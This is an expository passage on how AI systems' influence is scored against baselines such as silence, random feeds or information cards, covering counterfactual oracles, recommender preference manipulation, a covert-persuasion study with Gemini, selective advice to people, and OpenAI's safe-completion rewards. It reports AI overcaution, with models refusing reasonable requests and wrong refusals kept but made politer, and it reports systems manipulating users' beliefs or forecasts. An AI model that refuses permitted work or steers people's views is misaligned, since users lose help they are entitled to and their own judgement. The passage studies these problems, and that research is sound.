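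The designer still needs a default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply the recorded beliefs: simulate a policy the designer trusts, assume a rule for how beliefs normally develop, or freeze them as they are now. In the news simulation all three worked about equally well, though the first did slightly better. Real people are harder to simulate. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot determine the quantity needed for the score, so the designer must add assumptions about how people work. The designer must also be able to observe beliefs at least partly, and must decide which ones are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

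### Scoring a forecast that nobody reads

Forecasts raise the same problem, because people who read one may act on it and change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a question-answering system called a counterfactual oracle to avoid this. After the oracle answers, a random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden forecast, for instance by subtracting the squared error. The rest of the time, people read the forecast and the oracle receives a score of 0 regardless of the outcome.

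Suppose a town's health office asks how many people a dangerous combination of medicines will send to hospital next month. If nobody reads a forecast, 12 people will go. Pharmacists respond to a published forecast by checking prescriptions, which prevents half an admission for every admission forecast, so a forecast of f is followed by 12 − f/2 admissions.

An oracle rewarded for being right in public would forecast 8, which comes true once people have read it (12 − 8/2 = 8). The counterfactual oracle is scored only on hidden answers. If the mechanism hides 1 answer in 100, a forecast of 8 loses (12 − 8)² = 16 points on those occasions, or 0.16 on average, and a forecast of 12 loses nothing. The oracle cannot tell in advance which answers the mechanism will hide, so it forecasts 12 every time, and the health office almost always reads it.

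Six people then go to hospital. The forecast was wrong by half, but the town is better off than if it had read the accurate forecast of eight. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The forecast describes what would happen without the warning, which is what someone deciding whether to act needs to know.

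Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the profit would have been 6 and the published forecast was 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error shrank to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy could have forecast 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because publishing that forecast would have raised the profit by 75%. People who judged the two oracles by their published forecasts would therefore prefer the one that changes profits to match its forecasts.

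Silence is still ambiguous under this design, because the reference point is what happens when the oracle is silent on one particular occasion. If pharmacists take a missing forecast to mean a quiet month and check fewer prescriptions, 14 people might go to hospital instead of 12, and the oracle will learn to forecast 14.

Hiding some answers also depends on someone checking the outcome anyway. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment while the answer is hidden. Hiding an answer about dangerous medicines also leaves people without a warning. Holtman's version avoids this by hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world. The system plans as though people always saw a blank screen, while in reality they always see the answer. But it has to predict how people respond to a blank screen without ever having observed it.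 Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them as little as a blank screen.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design uses silence to choose questions rather than to score answers. The oracle may pick only from a short list of harmless answers, including a blank. The designer asks only questions whose best answer is the same whether the oracle gives it or leaves a blank. That rules out asking which share will rise if investors would buy whichever share the oracle named.

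*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the hidden answer in its plan for Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. A user can ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes the answer immediately. The answer doesn't actually have to be hidden, and training doesn't reward the system for what happens after it answers.

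According to the plan, such questions are dangerous when the assumed situation is impossible given everything the system has learned. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in that case the ratio is zero divided by zero. Every answer then fits the training equally well, and some hidden process could determine which one the system gives. The proposed safeguard is a second copy of the system, which estimates whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm but cannot change the forecast.

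This separates what will happen if nobody says anything from whether somebody should speak, two questions that the no-output baseline treats as one. But the check is also biased toward silence, because it covers only the harm from revealing an answer and can only block that answer. Unless the check also covers the harm from withholding the answer, silence will again always pass.

### Comparing with something other than silence

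A recommendation feed has no obvious silent state, since an empty feed is broken. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared feeds with one that picks items at random. They would have preferred to know how people's tastes would develop if people could see and absorb everything available. A random feed is a practical substitute, because at least no algorithm is choosing what to show.

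They scored their system on the sum of three quantities, rather than simply subtracting a penalty for departing from the random feed. The quantities were how much users engaged with its choices, how much they would have engaged with the same choices given their original tastes, and how much they would have engaged with them given the tastes they would have developed under the random feed. A system that showed nothing would score zero on all three, so this scoring does not reward silence.

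In a test on simulated users, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have had under the random feed. It had drawn users towards content they would originally have got nothing from. The system trained on all three measures scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Its engagement was about 30% lower, but its users' tastes stayed much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The researchers had designed the simulated environment to reward manipulation.

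Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also penalise some harmless changes. For example, someone who discovers a love of opera through a good recommendation might never have found it through a random feed. A random feed also has some influence, as the news simulation by Farquhar and colleagues showed. And the method does not work for advice, because an assistant that gave random answers about medicines would be far worse than a silent one.

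Written information is a more natural comparison for advice than silence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India form a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two-thirds of them discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The rest, the comparison group, read cards that also favoured one side.

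The table covers people who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured option. It shows how many moved at least halfway from their starting position to full agreement. In these conversations, the model was instructed to persuade without using manipulative tactics.

| Topic | After talking to the AI | After reading the cards | Odds with the AI relative to the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 300 of 600 (50%) | 315 of 546 (58%) | 0.73 |
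| Investments | 269 of 645 (42%) | 99 of 588 (17%) | 3.53 |

Compared with the cards, the AI was much more persuasive about investments but less persuasive about supplements, even though a larger share of people shifted after talking to it about supplements than about investments. The cards explain much of this contrast. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards may have worked so well because they looked like reviews from other users. People also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health, which may have contributed to the contrast.

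The sign of the supplement result therefore depends on the comparison. If 30% of people would have moved that far with no information, the same conversations would count as raising the share by 20 points instead of lowering it by 8. The experiment had no group that received no information, so it can't show whether this is true. Its comparison is still useful for deciding whether a chatbot is a riskier way to inform people than a leaflet.

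A card could also serve as the zero point in an influence penalty. Suppose a pharmacist writes a card about the two dangerous medicines, and 70% of people phone after reading it. Measured from the card, silence has an influence of 0.50, the vague remark 0.40 and the clear warning 0.10. The clear warning now has the most benefit and the smallest penalty, so it scores highest at every λ. But the card has this effect only because its advice is right. A card that wrongly reassured people would make the penalty favour false reassurance. A general-purpose assistant would also need a good card for every question, and a designer who had all those cards could give them to people directly instead of using the assistant.

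### Learning when to speak

A system can also learn from the results of its own silence. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people online to estimate how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break the terms of release before trial. The researchers knew whether each defendant had done so. Participants first gave their own estimate. A trained policy then decided whether to show them an algorithm's estimate, and they could then revise theirs.

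The researchers had trained the policy on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. The right choice was to show the algorithm's estimate if it was closer to the truth than the person's, and to withhold it otherwise. Staying silent when the algorithm's estimate was better therefore counted as a mistake, just as showing a worse one did.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score (1 is perfect) |
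|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the trained policy chose to show it | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was better than theirs | 0.825 |

The policy advised on 37% of cases and made the right choice in 74%. Its gain over constant advice was small but statistically significant. The last row, which relied on knowing the outcomes, shows how much a better policy could add. People who saw the estimate at random did worse than those who always saw it, so silence in itself did not help.

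Asking people for their own estimate first also limited the effect of silence. When the policy showed nothing, the first estimate became final, so nobody could revise it after noticing that no advice had come. This gives a clean reference point for each decision, and most assistants could get one the same way, by asking what the user is inclined to do before giving an answer.

However, the algorithm still influenced the first estimates. Participants who never saw its estimates put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave a zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving one themselves. Participants advised under the trained policy gave a zero in 11.0% of cases, so selective advice seems to have preserved this judgement.

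Silence on some cases may also have made people more likely to follow the advice on others. People adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 73.5% of the time when the trained policy chose which cases to show it on, and 30.5% of the time when they saw it on every case. Among those who saw it on random cases, people who happened to see it less often followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. They could not isolate the cause of the gap between 73.5% and 30.5%, but the pattern fits the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which confident people accepted more advice from an AI that had sometimes abstained. A policy trained on one case at a time does not account for any such effect across cases.

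*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a related system that estimates how likely a person is to accept its advice and gives it only if the chance is at least 50%. The system also subtracts a fixed amount each time the final decision differs from the person's own, to reflect the effort of reconciling the two. This works like an influence penalty with the person's own choice as the zero point. The amount is easier to justify than λ because a hospital could measure how long its doctors spend settling disagreements with a machine. But the acceptance rule withholds advice from the people least likely to accept it, and some of them will be badly wrong.

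### Rewarding a safe answer for being useful

Chatbots answer open questions, for which nobody has a record of the right result. OpenAI's approach, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, is to judge each reply on two scales from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the reply keeps to the company's written policy. Helpfulness is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers good alternatives. The reward is the product:

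reward = helpfulness × safety

The invented scores below show the effect for a question that has both innocent and dangerous uses.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that seriously breaks the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General answer without the dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

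Under the newer training, a flat refusal is perfectly safe but receives almost no reward. Under the older training, a model learned whether to comply or refuse, and refusing was the correct response to any request that looked harmful. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, though both asked for the same information. GPT-5, which had the newer training, declined to give the technical details for the version o3 had answered, but it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

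The company tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and a second compared GPT-5 with o3. In both, the model trained with the new method was safer when a request could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe when it was plainly malicious. Its failures were less severe, and its safe replies were substantially more helpful. The controlled comparison is the best evidence so far that a developer can stop rewarding empty refusals without making a model more dangerous.

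It does not show that the model refuses only when it should. Suppose a full answer scores 1 if it counts as safe and 0 if not, and the model estimates the probability that it is safe as p. If a flat refusal scores 0.1, answering has the higher expected score when p is above 10%. If the model can instead refuse with good suggestions and score 0.5, p must be above 50%. So as the model gets better at declining gracefully, an answer needs a higher probability of being safe to be the better choice. This may be part of why models can decline so many reasonable requests while sounding considerate, as in the tests by Pattison and colleagues.

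*ALTSTEER* (2026), part of a growing body of work on constructive refusals, goes further in this direction. It adjusts a model while it is running so that it explains its refusals and suggests alternatives. The method deliberately doesn't change which requests the model refuses, so harmless requests that were wrongly refused before are still refused, though more kindly.

Both of OpenAI's scores also depend only on the request and the reply. Nobody checks what the user does next, so the scores don't measure influence or use the no-output baseline. A general answer about how medicines interact could score well without telling a user that the two they are about to take are dangerous together. Users may not notice the omission, as with the evasive answers that Zheng and colleagues tested, and a judge who rates helpfulness from the text alone could miss it too.

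Developers have also counted unhelpfulness as a drawback in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats failing to help as a loss in most cases, even if the loss is sometimes worth accepting. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier revision, OpenAI promised people the freedom to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm.

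A sentence in such a document changes a model only if training uses it. The safe-completion work is the clearest case. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to test whether the reply would make harm meaningfully easier, instead of whether the user wanted advice or instructions. It then had a model consult the relevant policy while writing example answers, and trained on those examples. The results are evidence for the new policy and the training together, and do not show how much the wording contributed. A developer that changed only its public document might see no effect.

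### Who decides what silence costs

Anyone who penalizes silence has to say when silence is bad, and people adopted the baseline partly to avoid having to do that. Noti and Chen's results show that the problem is real. People with the trained policy wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk than people without advice did (23% instead of 53%), but they also wrongly rated more of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low risk (51% instead of 36%). Under the scoring rule, this was an improvement, and a defendant would probably agree, but a victim of one of the later crimes might not.

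Scoring silence at zero is also a judgement about the value of a warning. When the penalty is measured from silence, an assistant that says nothing about a dangerous combination of medicines gets the same score as one that says nothing about the weather. A designer who doesn't choose a value for the warning leaves it at zero without discussing it.

The penalty for silence can also be approximate. In the earlier scoring, a good answer earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 19. If silence loses 1 point, answering scores better on average than silence when the chance of a good answer is above 90%. If silence loses 3 points, the threshold is 80%. Two designers who choose these penalties differ by a factor of three, but they will want the same behaviour from the assistant unless the chance of a good answer is between 80% and 90%.

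People could not agree, even roughly, on the value of some kinds of influence. No developer should decide how much it is worth to change someone's vote, for example. The designer can instead treat the vote as delicate, so that the assistant gets no reward for shifting it, and reward only the accuracy of what it tells people. The assistant could still be selective about whose scandals it mentions. To test for this, a designer can ask the same questions about both candidates and compare what the answers leave out, which doesn't require deciding who ought to win. Someone must still judge which omissions matter, but that is a much smaller question than which candidate deserves the vote.
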